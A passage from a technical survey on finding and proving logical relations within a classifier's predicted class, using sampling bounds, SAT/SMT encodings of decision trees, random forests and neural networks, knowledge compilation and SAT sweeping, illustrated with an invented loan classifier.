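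The remedy is to bound the probability that any of them survives. An incompatibility with a violation rate above 1% survives n draws with probability less than 0.99ⁿ, which is less than e^(−0.01n). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any such incompatibility survives is below 760 × e^(−0.01n). Setting this to 0.05 gives

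n = ln(760 / 0.05) / 0.01 ≈ 963.

Using 0.99ⁿ instead of the exponential approximation gives 959. With 95% confidence, every incompatibility that survives 963 approved inputs has a violation rate of at most 1%. The inputs must be drawn independently, but the relations can depend on each other, because the sum is an upper bound either way. The bound covers all 760 relations at once, so the tester can choose which survivors to report after seeing the data.

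The required number of inputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of relations, so testing more relations takes few extra inputs. Including the 9,120 possible incompatibilities among three literals raises the requirement from 963 to 1,220 inputs. Equivalences need no extra inputs, but the limit on each one's violation rate is 2% instead of 1%, because an equivalence consists of two incompatibilities.

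### Explanations computed from a sample

Researchers have mostly used samples of a classifier's behavior to explain single decisions. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, analyze abductive explanations that need to hold only for the sampled inputs. Checking whether a set of feature values guarantees the class on a sample of m inputs with n features takes time proportional to mn, however complicated the classifier is, while the same check over the whole input space is coNP-complete.

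Their example shows what can go wrong. A classifier with four yes/no features returns 1 if the first two are both 1 or the last two are both 1. The sample contains six inputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the sample, "feature 1 is 1" is an explanation for the fifth input, but only because the sample has no input in which feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0. The classifier returns 0 for one such input, (1, 0, 0, 0). The same gap makes features 1 and 2 equivalent on the sample within the class, since they have the same value in all three rows with output 1. This equivalence is false for the classifier, which also returns 1 for (1, 0, 1, 1).

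Sample-based explanations can contradict each other. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier decides whether animals are mammals, and its output is explained by "milks its young" for a mouse and "lays eggs" for an eagle. A platypus does both, so the two explanations assign it to different classes. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method can always return an explanation made of the input's own feature values, keep it free of unnecessary values, and prevent such conflicts. They also prove that if a method returns every set of values that passes the check on the sample, enlarging the sample can only remove explanations. Similarly, the list of relations that hold in a sample can only shrink as rows are added, because a new row can refute a relation but never restore one.

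Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, prove that an explanation that holds on a sample is certain to hold on every larger sample exactly when the original sample already contains every input the explanation covers. In their example, a classifier has three yes/no features, and the sample contains six of the eight possible inputs. For the input (0, 0, 0), the explanation "feature 1 is 0" passes the sample check but covers (0, 1, 0), which the sample lacks. The explanation "features 2 and 3 are both 0" covers only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which are both in the sample with the same output, so no further input can refute it.

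The argument also applies to relations within a class. A sample proves that two conditions are incompatible if it contains every possible input that satisfies both and the classifier puts none of those inputs in the class. In the loan example, four of the 16 inputs have both a job and a guarantor. The classifier rejects all four, so running it on them proves the incompatibility. With 20 yes/no features, proving that two literals are incompatible would take 2¹⁸ = 262,144 runs.

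Mencía and colleagues also note that contrastive explanations from a sample are valid over the whole input space. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output. The pair of inputs that refutes decision independence can therefore come from a sample instead of a solver.

Comparing inputs is also a way to compute explanations. For every sampled input of another class, a program lists the features in which it differs from the input to be explained. An explanation must contain at least one feature from each list, or it would also cover an input of the wrong class. Finding some minimal explanation this way is fast, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, therefore favor features that appear in many lists. On 35 real-world datasets, their explanations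 contained 2.48 features on average, compared with 2.36 for the shortest possible, and took less than a second to compute.

### Rules that may sometimes fail

An explanation that must fit every sampled input can become long. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) instead limit the explanation to at most k features and allow it to misclassify some samples. To explain the output f(x) for an input x, they run the classifier on random inputs and give the results to a constraint solver. Each set of at most k features gives the rule "if these features have the same values as in x, the output is f(x), and otherwise it is the other class". The solver looks for the rule that misclassifies the fewest sampled inputs.

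Their guarantee concerns the precision error, the probability that an input matching x on the chosen features gets a different output. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected precision error is at most ε above the overall error rate of the best possible rule with k features. For d yes/no features, their proof requires

m ≥ (2/ε²) × [k ln d + ln(2/δ)]

samples. With 60 features, five of them in the rule, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 4,833. The k ln d term has the same origin as ln 760 in the calculation for incompatibilities, because the proof must cover every rule the solver could choose. The dependence on 1/ε² makes high accuracy expensive. It arises because even the best rule may have errors, and comparing nonzero error rates takes more data than finding a single violation.

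The guarantee holds on average over inputs and may not hold for a particular input. A rule can have a low overall error rate and still be unreliable in the cases it is meant to explain. For example, if its conditions occur in only 1% of inputs, being wrong on all of those inputs adds one percentage point to its overall error rate.

Koriche and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on 25 tabular datasets and compared it with Anchors, a widely used heuristic that also produces if-then rules from samples. With rules of up to five features, their main version had a lower average precision error than Anchors on every dataset. Its error was below 20% on 20 datasets and below 10% on nine of these. The lowest error for Anchors on any dataset was 28%, partly because its rules sometimes predict a different class from the one the network gave the input. Anchors took less than a second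 per explanation, while the solver often used its full 60-second limit. The experiments show that short rules can often predict a trained classifier's output well, which is a much weaker result than an exact relation. On a dataset about primary tumors, even the solver's rules were wrong 66% of the time.

### Incomplete records

Column comparison requires a truth value in every cell, but archived decisions often have missing fields. One line of work on learning and logic handles these gaps by combining each record with background knowledge. It uses Leslie Valiant's PAC ("probably approximately correct") semantics, in which a formula is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1 − ε for a random draw. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, showed how to answer queries about propositional formulas from incomplete examples without first writing down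 the rules that the examples support. Mocanu, Belle and Juba extended this to arithmetic in *Polynomial-Time Implicit Learnability in SMT*.

Their algorithm takes a background formula, a query and m incomplete records. For each record, a solver checks whether the background formula and the known values together entail the query. The algorithm accepts the query if this check fails for at most a proportion ε of the records. In one example, the background formula includes the constraint that a room's carbon monoxide level is below 180, and the query is whether the level divided by the number of occupants is at most 60. Three records give 3, 4 and 5 occupants but no carbon monoxide reading. In all three cases, the background formula and the record together entail the query, though neither does alone. The algorithm has in effect learned that there are at least three occupants, without stating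 this as a rule.

The guarantee has a margin γ on either side of the threshold. With

m = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

independent records, the algorithm gives the right answer in two cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. It rejects the query if the background formula implies it with probability below 1 − ε − γ. It accepts if some formula would complete the derivation and the known values establish that formula with probability at least 1 − ε + γ. Between the two cases, either answer is possible. For γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 14,979 records, about 50 times the 300 needed to limit the violation rate of a relation with no observed violations.

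To apply the method to a relation within a class, the tester could use incomplete records of approved applicants, with the background constraint as the background formula. For example, the claim might be that every approved applicant is employed or owns a home. A record that shows a job entails this claim even if the home ownership field is missing. If the record shows no job and that field is missing, it doesn't entail the claim, so it counts against the claim even if the applicant owns a home. A rejection can therefore result from missing data, so it does not refute a relation the way a witness does.

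This is still only a proposal for classifiers, because the existing experiments concern a different problem. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (Rader, Mocanu and colleagues, 2020) presents the first implementation, which uses the SMT solver Z3, and extends the method to values known only to lie in an interval. The paper tests the method on linear programs, which seek the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, and compares it with IncaLP, which first learns an explicit set of constraints from examples. On a pollution-control problem, IncaLP found no constraints in 25% of runs at the lower of two noise levels and in 59% at the higher, while the implicit method always returned an attainable value. When IncaLP did succeed on noisy data, its estimates were closer to the true optimum than the implicit method's. The implicit method also produces no list of constraints,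 so it can test a proposed relation but cannot suggest new ones.

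## Translating a trained classifier into logical constraints

Sampling only requires running the classifier, but a solver needs a class formula. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili et al., 2021) calls an encoding equivalent to a classifier only if the two agree on every input. The paths of a decision tree directly provide such an encoding.

### Decision trees and rule lists

Each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is a series of test results, which becomes a conjunction. The class formula is the disjunction of all paths that end in the class. Suppose the invented loan classifier is a tree that tests employment first and the guarantor second, and tests home ownership only if the applicant has a guarantor and no job. Two paths end in approval, which gives the familiar formula

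(E ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬E ∧ G ∧ O).

Three paths end in rejection: E ∧ G, ¬E ∧ ¬G, and ¬E ∧ G ∧ ¬O. An approved applicant follows none of them, so negating all three gives another formula for approval:

(¬E ∨ ¬G) ∧ (E ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ ¬G ∨ O).

This is a conjunction of clauses, or conjunctive normal form (CNF), the input format of most SAT solvers. It also makes some relations visible, because every rejection path is a combination of conditions that no approved applicant has. The first two clauses together make "employed" equivalent to "no guarantor".

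Simple queries on a single tree don't need a solver. To check whether any approved applicant satisfies a conjunction of literals, a program can compare the conjunction with each approval path. E ∧ G conflicts with the first approval path on G and with the second on E, so the two literals are incompatible within the class. Each path comparison takes time proportional to the number of features plus the length of the path. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) builds several algorithms on this comparison.

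In a decision graph, branches can merge again, so the number of paths can be exponential in the size of the graph. Darwiche avoids listing the paths by building one subformula for each node and sharing it among all the paths through that node. The size of the resulting formula grows linearly with the size of the graph.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class. The loan classifier can take this form too: reject if employed with a guarantor; otherwise approve if employed; otherwise approve if there is a guarantor and the applicant owns a home; otherwise reject. In the encoding, each rule needs the negations of all the rules before it:

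(¬(E ∧ G) ∧ E) ∨ (¬(E ∧ G) ∧ ¬E ∧ G ∧ O).

This simplifies to the formula from the tree. If the encoder omitted the first ¬(E ∧ G), the formula would approve every employed applicant, and the solver would return an applicant with both a job and a guarantor as a false witness.

### Trees that differ only in shape

The loan classifier could also be a tree that tests the guarantor first and employment second. The two trees give the same answer for all 16 inputs, so their class formulas are logically equivalent and every query about the approved class has the same result for both. Only relations that come from such queries are properties of the classifier. Employment seems to determine how much a guarantor matters in the first tree, and the reverse seems true in the second, but this difference comes only from the order in which each tree tests the features.

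Learning algorithms produce many such duplicates. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, listed all trees up to depth three whose training score, which combines errors with a penalty for each leaf, was within 0.02 of the best possible. They then counted how many different functions these trees compute. The averages over five splits of each dataset were:

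| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without splits that give the same answer on both sides | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Measures that depend on a decision tree's shape can differ between trees that make the same predictions. For example, suppose a tree tests two features and predicts the class exactly when both are true. A common importance score gives one feature twice the importance of the other, and swapping the order of the tests reverses the ranking.

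To detect duplicate trees, McTavish and colleagues reduce each tree to a shortest formula with the Quine-McCluskey method. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that this reduction can take exponential time and that a much simpler test is enough. The test compares every path of one tree with every path of the other that ends in a different class. The trees compute the same function exactly when every such pair of paths contains conflicting tests, because otherwise some input can follow both paths and the trees classify it differently.

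On trees designed to be hard for it, the older method took 2,789 seconds for 39 nodes and had not finished after 150,000 seconds for 45 nodes. The path comparison took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes. There can also be more than one shortest formula, so the older method could report two equivalent trees as different unless its software always chooses the same one.

### Random forests

Each tree in a random forest votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. The usual encoding adds a yes/no variable for each tree's vote. Take an invented forest of three trees with one test each: the first votes for approval if the applicant is employed, the second if there is no guarantor, and the third if the applicant owns a home. Approval becomes

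(a₁ ↔ E) ∧ (a₂ ↔ ¬G) ∧ (a₃ ↔ O) ∧ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2).

In a trained forest, each tree's path formula replaces the single literal, and standard methods turn the counting constraint into clauses. In this example, an applicant with a guarantor and no job gets at most one vote, so "not employed" and "has a guarantor" are incompatible within the approved class. No tree tests both features, so the relation comes entirely from the vote.

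*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) points out that this encoding is not yet a class formula, because of the added variables. The forest approves an employed home owner without a guarantor, but the formula is false for this applicant if a₁ is false. This doesn't matter when we add two conditions and ask for a solution, because the solver looks for vote values that make the formula true, and only the trees' real votes can.

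Negating the whole encoding to describe rejection would be a mistake, because the solver could set a₁ to false and return this approved applicant as a rejected one. A correct encoding of rejection keeps the three equivalences and changes only the last part, to a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1. In the two-copy tests for definability and decision independence, each copy also needs its own vote variables.

With more than two classes, counting the votes for one class is not enough. Ji and Darwiche give the example of ten trees and three classes. A class with four votes wins if the others have three each, but loses if one of them has five. The encoding therefore has to compare classes in pairs. Let vᵢ be the number of votes for class i among n trees. Then vᵢ ≥ vⱼ exactly when

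vᵢ + (n − vⱼ) ≥ n,

where n − vⱼ is the number of trees that do not vote for class j. This is again a constraint that at least n of 2n statements are true, and class i needs one such constraint for each rival.

These constraints put a tied input in both classes. Ji and Darwiche resolved ties, which affected fewer than 1% of the inputs in their tests, by ranking the classes. But for an exact proof, the encoding must use the same tie-breaking rule as the software that runs the forest, because a tied input can be the only counterexample to a relation. Some software, such as the scikit-learn library, averages the trees' class probabilities instead of counting votes, so the encoding needs arithmetic.

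Ji and Darwiche also show how to avoid vote variables by using a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two values and output the larger and the smaller. The larger of two truth values is their "or", and the smaller is their "and". If the network's inputs are the trees' formulas for a class, its k-th output is a formula that is true exactly when at least k trees vote for that class.

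The result is a circuit, in which larger formulas can share subformulas. Expressing a majority in CNF without added variables would take exponential size. For forests of 15 to 100 trees on 19 datasets, the program built the circuits for all classes in at most 7.11 seconds. With 1,000 trees, the slowest case took 324 seconds and produced 3.8 million nodes. The circuit must be converted to CNF for an ordinary SAT solver, which reintroduces added variables, but it is a good starting point for compilation.

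### Neural networks

The easiest neural networks to encode are binarized ones, whose inputs, weights and neuron outputs all have only two values, +1 and −1. A neuron outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its n inputs plus a constant b is at least zero. Each input that has the same sign as its weight adds 1 to the sum, and each of the others subtracts 1. If k inputs agree with their weights, the sum is k − (n − k), so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

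k ≥ (n − b) / 2.

This is a cardinality constraint, which requires at least a certain number of literals to be true. For example, suppose a neuron has inputs E, G and O, weights +1, −1 and +1, and b = 0. It outputs +1 when at least two of E, ¬G and O are true. The three-tree forest computes the same function, so the two models have the same relations within the approved class. In a larger network, every neuron gets a variable that is equivalent to its constraint, and these variables are the inputs to the next layer.

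Darwiche describes a method for networks with binary inputs and outputs and integer weights. It compiles each neuron into a decision graph in time proportional to n times W, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron and W is the sum of the absolute values of its weights and threshold. To handle real-valued weights, the method multiplies them by a constant and truncates the results to integers. A proof then applies to the network with truncated weights and may not hold for the original. The method has worked for networks with hundreds of inputs.

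Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An SMT solver can treat each unit as two cases of linear arithmetic:

(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ h = 0).

Two such units are enough for the loan classifier. Let e, g and o be 1 if the applicant is employed, has a guarantor or owns a home, and 0 otherwise. The invented network computes

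h₁ = max(0, e − g)

h₂ = max(0, g + o − e − 1)

and approves if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1. The first unit outputs 1 for an employed applicant without a guarantor, and the second outputs 1 for a home owner with a guarantor and no job. In every other case both output 0.

To test whether an approved applicant can have both a job and a guarantor, the solver adds the constraints e = 1 and g = 1. The first weighted sum is then 0, so h₁ = 0. The second is o − 1, which is never positive, so h₂ = 0. Their sum cannot reach the 1 needed for approval, so the query is unsatisfiable and no approved applicant has both. Both units were easy to resolve here, but a network with m units can have up to 2ᵐ combinations of cases, which limits the size of network that solvers can handle. The solver's results can also differ from the deployed network's, because the solver computes exactly and the network rounds.

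### Features with more than two values

A SAT solver has only yes/no variables, so a feature such as housing, with the values "owns", "rents" and "other", becomes three variables. Nothing yet prevents the solver from making two of them true, or none. An exactly-one constraint fixes this:

(own ∨ rent ∨ other) ∧ ¬(own ∧ rent) ∧ ¬(own ∧ other) ∧ ¬(rent ∧ other).

Requiring exactly one of k values to hold takes one clause for "at least one" and k(k − 1)/2 clauses for "at most one". The sequential counter, an alternative encoding of "at most one", needs only a number of clauses proportional to k, but adds k − 1 auxiliary variables.

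For a numeric feature, each threshold in the model becomes a variable. McTavish and colleagues mention a dataset with the variables "age < 5" and "age < 8", where the first cannot be true while the second is false. The encoding needs the implication

(age < 5) → (age < 8),

and one such implication between each pair of neighboring thresholds is enough. With ten thresholds, nine implications reduce 1,024 combinations of truth values to the eleven possible intervals. In a forest, the list must contain the thresholds from all trees. Darwiche reports forests in which a single feature ends up with thousands of intervals.

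Without these constraints, the solver can return impossible witnesses, such as an applicant who both owns and rents, or one whose value for some feature is under 5 but not under 8. The constraints also lead it to find true but worthless relations. For example, "owns" is incompatible with "rents" in every class of every model that uses this encoding. A feature with ten values produces 45 such incompatibilities, and one with twenty thresholds produces 190 implications.

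To filter out incompatibilities that come only from the encoding, we repeat each successful query without the class formula. This leaves B ∧ p ∧ q, where B contains only the exactly-one and ordering constraints. If this formula is unsatisfiable, the incompatibility between p and q comes from the encoding. If it is satisfiable, the incompatibility depends on the class formula. Constraints about the domain, such as that nobody under 18 is retired, need a separate comparison.

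Darwiche's decision tree for age and body mass index gives an example of each kind. The tree answers "yes" for patients under 18 with an index of at least 30, patients from 18 to 39 with at least 27, and patients 40 or over with at least 25. Within this class, "index under 27" is incompatible with "under 40". The filter keeps this relation because many possible patients satisfy both conditions. It removes the incompatibility between "index under 27" and "index at least 30" because that holds for any patient.

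An equivalence can be trivial in only one direction. Suppose "under 18" and "under 40" are equivalent among approved applicants. Anyone under 18 is also under 40, but the converse is a finding about the classifier, which approves nobody from 18 to 39. The filter should therefore test the two directions separately. A feature's definition can also rule out a relation. Two values of one feature can never be logically independent, because they cannot both be true.

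### Dsat and native discrete variables

Splitting a feature into yes/no variables also makes the solver's work harder. SAT solvers make most of their progress by unit resolution: when only one literal in a clause can still be true, it must be true. Zhang, Zhou and Darwiche (2026), in *Dsat*, give an example with two variables X and Y, each with the values 1 to 4. One constraint is that X is 1 or 3 or Y is 1 or 2. The other is that X is 2 or 4. Clearly Y must be 1 or 2. But after the standard conversion, the constraints become

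(x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ y₁ ∨ y₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₄)

plus the exactly-one clauses. No clause has a single literal, so unit resolution cannot start, and the solver has to guess a value and explore the consequences.

Dsat is a SAT solver that works on the original variables. Its literals are sets of values, such as "X is 2 or 4". Given this literal, it removes the values 1 and 3 from X everywhere, which leaves "Y is 1 or 2" in the first constraint. Otherwise, it works like a modern SAT solver, learning a new clause from every dead end.

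Zhang and colleagues compared Dsat with the SAT solver Cadical and with PicatSAT, a constraint solver that converts discrete variables to Boolean ones. On random problems whose variables had 64 values, Dsat took about 0.1 seconds, PicatSAT almost 2 and Cadical about 10. On the largest planning problems, which involved rearranging 23 blocks and had variables with up to 1,058 values, Dsat took about 2 seconds and Cadical about 90. Dsat was faster despite lacking many of Cadical's techniques. Its advantage grew with the number of values, so there is little reason to switch to Dsat for a classifier with only yes/no features.

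A third experiment converted the circuits of 29 class formulas from trained random forests, with features of up to 72 values, into CNF. Before adding a clause, the program uses the solver to check whether the existing clauses already entail it. For a forest of 30 trees trained on thyroid data, the conversion was about ten times faster with Dsat than with Cadical, and the resulting CNF had fewer and stronger clauses. These entailment tests have the same form as queries for incompatibility, so the experiment is good evidence that Dsat would also help in a search for relations, although Zhang and colleagues did not run such a search.

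### Compiling once and querying many times

A SAT solver mostly starts over with each query. Compilation converts the class formula once into a form that makes many queries easy. One such form is the deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF) circuit. In a d-DNNF circuit, "not" applies only to single variables, the parts joined by an "and" share no variables, and no two parts joined by an "or" can be true at once.

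The formula (E ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬E ∧ G ∧ O) already meets these conditions because its two parts require opposite values of E. The first part leaves O and A free, so it covers four inputs. The second leaves only A free, so it covers two. No input satisfies both parts, so the class has 4 + 2 = 6 members. To count the approved home owners, we set O to true. Each part then leaves only A free, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. A program can fill in all four cells of the table for two features in the same way, with one pass through the circuit per cell. A zero means that the combination is impossible.

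Compound conditions take more work, because adding one to a d-DNNF can destroy the properties that make it useful. They are better handled with ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), which are decision graphs that test features in the same order on every path. If the diagrams for the class and the condition use the same order, a program can combine them in time roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. Once fully simplified, two OBDDs with the same order are identical exactly when they represent the same function, so the simplified diagram does not depend on the original model's structure. However, an OBDD can be much larger than a d-DNNF for the same function.

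Compilation also works for models that contain no logic. Darwiche illustrates this with a naive Bayes classifier that infers pregnancy from three tests and answers "yes" if the probability is at least 0.90. The program tries the test results one after another. If the first test is positive and the second negative, the probability is 0.948. If the results are reversed, it is 0.924. The third test has the same effect on the decision in both cases, so the program merges the two branches. The result is a decision graph that makes the same decisions as the classifier without using probabilities.

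Ji and Darwiche measured how long random forests take to compile and how large the results are. For 100 trees trained on thyroid data with 21 features, a plain circuit for one class took 0.7 seconds to build and had about 9,400 nodes. Compiling it into decision graphs took 2,228 seconds and produced 293,000 nodes. The program then found all abductive explanations of a decision in 0.03 seconds on average.

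The number of trees in a forest is a poor guide to how long the translation takes and how large the result is. A forest of 100 trees that classifies irises by four features took 3.9 seconds per class and shrank to 119 nodes, while a forest of 25 trees that classifies wines by 13 features took 3,155 seconds and grew to 2.6 million nodes.

These decision graphs explain single decisions, but for forests with two classes they can also answer queries about relations. A path in such a graph never tests a feature for a value that an earlier test has ruled out, so each path has at least one input that follows it. To check whether two literals are compatible within the class, a program deletes the branches that contradict either literal and looks for a remaining path to "true", all in a single pass through the graph. Compiling a forest into a graph saves computation over thousands of such queries,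 but for a handful, separate solver calls usually take less.

### Black boxes and surrogates

When a model's internals are unavailable or too complex to encode, one can train a simpler surrogate to imitate the model and encode the surrogate instead. The ASTERYX method builds a surrogate that imitates the model near a single input. It generates similar inputs, labels them with the original model's predictions, trains a random forest on them and converts the forest to CNF.

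Boumazouza and colleagues demonstrate this on a neural network that predicts a US representative's party from 16 votes. Near the chosen input, a surrogate forest of three trees reached an accuracy of 91.66%. Two of its trees have the formulas

y₁ ↔ X₅ ∧ (¬X₅ ∨ ¬X₁₅ ∨ X₄)

y₂ ↔ X₄ ∧ (¬X₄ ∨ ¬X₁₁ ∨ X₁₆),

where X₄ is the vote on a physician fee freeze and X₅ the vote on aid to El Salvador. If both are false, neither tree votes "Republican", and the third tree alone has no majority. "Not X₄" and "not X₅" are therefore incompatible within the surrogate's Republican class.

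That proof applies only to the three trees. The neural network disagreed with them on about one in twelve nearby inputs, any of which could be a counterexample. Farther from the chosen input, there is no reason to expect the network and the trees to agree.

A proof about the surrogate still limits how often the black box can violate the relation. Suppose no input in the surrogate's class satisfies both p and q. If the black box puts an input that satisfies both in the class, the two models disagree on that input. So if they disagree on a proportion ε of inputs and the black box puts a proportion c in the class, the violation rate within the black box's class is at most ε/c. With 5% disagreement and a class that contains half of all inputs, the limit is 10%. Directly sampling 300 class members and finding no violation gives a limit of 1%, so a surrogate has to be very accurate before its proofs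 give a tighter limit than simple testing.

Surrogates are more useful for finding counterexamples. If the solver finds a counterexample for the surrogate, we can run the black box on it. If the black box also puts it in the class, the relation is false for the black box too, however poor the surrogate is elsewhere.

### Checking the encoding

Even a direct encoding can be wrong. Common mistakes include writing "less than" for "at most", leaving out an exactly-one constraint, using the wrong tie-breaking rule and ignoring a step that rescales the inputs. Running the deployed classifier on every witness catches many of these errors. The test should use the same software that processes real applications, so that it includes any rescaling.

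Nobody can check an "unsatisfiable" answer this way, because it comes without an input. The answer is wrong if the encoding leaves out members of the class. The best test is to collect inputs that the real classifier puts in the class and confirm that each satisfies the formula. Random inputs are not enough, because errors tend to occur on rare inputs. The collection should include values at each threshold and just on either side, and inputs on which a forest's trees tie.

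A solver can perform some checks on its own. Every input belongs to exactly one class, so under the exactly-one and ordering constraints, the conjunction of any two class formulas should be unsatisfiable, as should the conjunction of the negations of all the class formulas. A forest encoding that ignores ties fails the first check.

Another check is to encode the classifier in two different ways, for example once from a tree's approval paths and once from its negated rejection paths. If D₁ and D₂ are the two encodings, any solution of D₁ ⊕ D₂ is an input on which they differ, and running the real classifier on that input shows which one is wrong. If there is no solution, the encodings agree on every input, but both may still contain the same mistake about the model.

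## Searching the whole input space with SAT and SMT queries

A solver query decides a single relation, which has to be specified in advance. To discover new relations, a program has to generate candidates and test them all. Most candidates are false, and an input that refutes one usually refutes several others too. A search that checks the remaining candidates against each such input therefore needs far fewer solver calls than one that sends every candidate to the solver.

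### The search loop

The search starts with a language of conditions, which determines the candidates the program will generate. The language might contain all pairs of literals or all conjunctions of up to three literals, plus any compound conditions the tester adds by hand. The search can find only relations expressible in this language.

The program then collects some members of the class and evaluates every condition on them. If the class is rare, random inputs may not include any members, but the solver can supply some as models of the class formula. The results for each condition form its signature, a string with one bit for each known member, like a column in the earlier sample tables. The program compares signatures and discards every equivalence or incompatibility they refute, without calling the solver.

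Next, the program sends one of the remaining candidates to the solver, together with the class formula and any background constraint. An "unsatisfiable" answer proves the relation. If the solver returns a witness instead, the program adds a bit for that witness to every signature, which removes the candidate and often others. If the solver reaches its time limit, the program puts the candidate on a separate list. The loop continues until no untested candidates remain.

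Once the loop has refuted all four incompatibilities between two conditions and their negations, it has a witness for each of the four combinations, so it can establish that the conditions are logically independent without a separate search.

### A run on the loan classifier

The six pairs of features in the invented loan classifier give 24 possible incompatibilities between two literals within the approved class. Suppose the program already knows three approved applicants, whose values for E, G, O and A, in that order, are 1000, 1011 and 0110. The signatures are then 110 for "employed", 001 for "has a guarantor", 011 for "home owner" and 010 for "over 60".

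Each applicant refutes six candidates, one for each pair of features. The first two refute one candidate in common, because both are employed and have no guarantor, so the three applicants refute 17 candidates in total. The solver has to deal with the other seven:

| Combination that may be impossible | Result |
|---|---|
| Not employed, over 60 | Satisfiable, with witness 0111 |
| Guarantor, over 60 | Refuted by the same witness, no call needed |
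| Not a home owner, over 60 | Satisfiable, with witness 1001 |
| Employed, guarantor | Unsatisfiable |
| Not employed, no guarantor | Unsatisfiable |
| Not employed, not a home owner | Unsatisfiable |
| Guarantor, not a home owner | Unsatisfiable |

Two satisfiable calls rule out three candidates, and four unsatisfiable calls prove the rest, so the search takes 6 calls instead of 24. The witnesses also confirm that age is logically independent of each of the other features.

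The program could make even fewer calls by joining all seven candidates with "or" and asking for an approved applicant who satisfies at least one of them. The first two answers would again be 0111 and 1001, in either order. The third would be "unsatisfiable", which proves the last four relations together. Each of these three calls is harder for the solver, though. If the last one reaches the time limit, all four relations remain undecided.

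### SAT sweeping

The loop comes from circuit verification, where engineers call it SAT sweeping. They usually use it to show that an optimized circuit computes the same function as the original. A single query about the outputs can be too hard for a solver, but the two circuits often contain many pairs of internal signals that always match. Proving these smaller equivalences first makes the final one much easier to prove.

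*Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) describes the procedure. Random simulation groups the signals that might be equivalent. For each candidate pair, the solver looks for an input that makes the first signal true and the second false, and then for one that does the reverse. If it finds either input, the program simulates the circuit on it and splits every group whose members now differ. If it finds neither, the program replaces one signal with the other. The procedure normally works from the circuit's inputs toward its outputs. *ReVEAL* (2025), a system for verifying multiplier circuits, works in the same order when it compares two circuits.

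*A Signal Correlation Guided Circuit-SAT Solver* by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2004) describes an efficient way to form the groups. Their program simulates 32 random inputs at once, so each signal produces a 32-bit word. It uses this word as a hash table key, which groups signals with the same behavior without comparing them in pairs. It also looks up the word with every bit flipped, to find signals that are always opposite. Simulation stops after four rounds in a row reveal no new difference.

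Lu and colleagues use the groups to create small subproblems that are probably unsatisfiable, which their solver tries before the main problem. As it tries and fails to satisfy a subproblem, it learns clauses that remain valid for the whole circuit. On unsatisfiable circuit problems and on difficult ones from Intel, this technique made the solver about ten times as fast as leading solvers without it. A search for relations in a classifier can benefit in the same way if it keeps one solver running with the class formula loaded, instead of starting a new one for each candidate.

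Some sweeping programs use SAT for only some pairs. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) chooses between SAT and exact simulation for each pair, and *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping* (2023) simulates every combination of input values when the relevant part of the circuit has fewer than 16 inputs. The same limit is reasonable for classifiers. Fifteen yes/no features give 32,768 combinations, and running the classifier on all of them is easier than encoding it as a formula.

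The method needs two changes to work on a classifier. First, engineers compare signals on all inputs, but a relation within a class concerns only its members, so every query must include the class formula, and inputs from other classes are useless as witnesses. Second, engineers merge equivalent signals to make a circuit smaller, whereas the program can drop one of two equivalent conditions to shorten the list of candidates. It can also give each proved relation to the solver as an extra clause. For example, ¬E ∨ ¬G is true of every approved applicant, so adding it cannot change any answer about the approved class, and it may make later answers faster.

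### Conditions with numbers

With an SMT solver, the loop also works for conditions that contain arithmetic, such as "income is at least twice the debt". But a numeric condition can have infinitely many thresholds. The search can either consider only the thresholds that occur in the model, or leave the threshold open and determine it from the witnesses.

Suppose a lender approves an applicant exactly when income minus twice the debt is at least 10, with both amounts nonnegative and in thousands of dollars. We want the largest t such that every approved applicant's income exceeds their debt by at least t. We first ask the solver for an approved applicant whose income exceeds their debt by less than 20. It might return an income of 16 and a debt of 2, which rules out any t above 14. We then ask for a difference below 14, and the solver might return an income of 10 and no debt. A third query,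 for a difference below 10, is unsatisfiable, so the lender's rule implies a bound of t = 10 without stating it.

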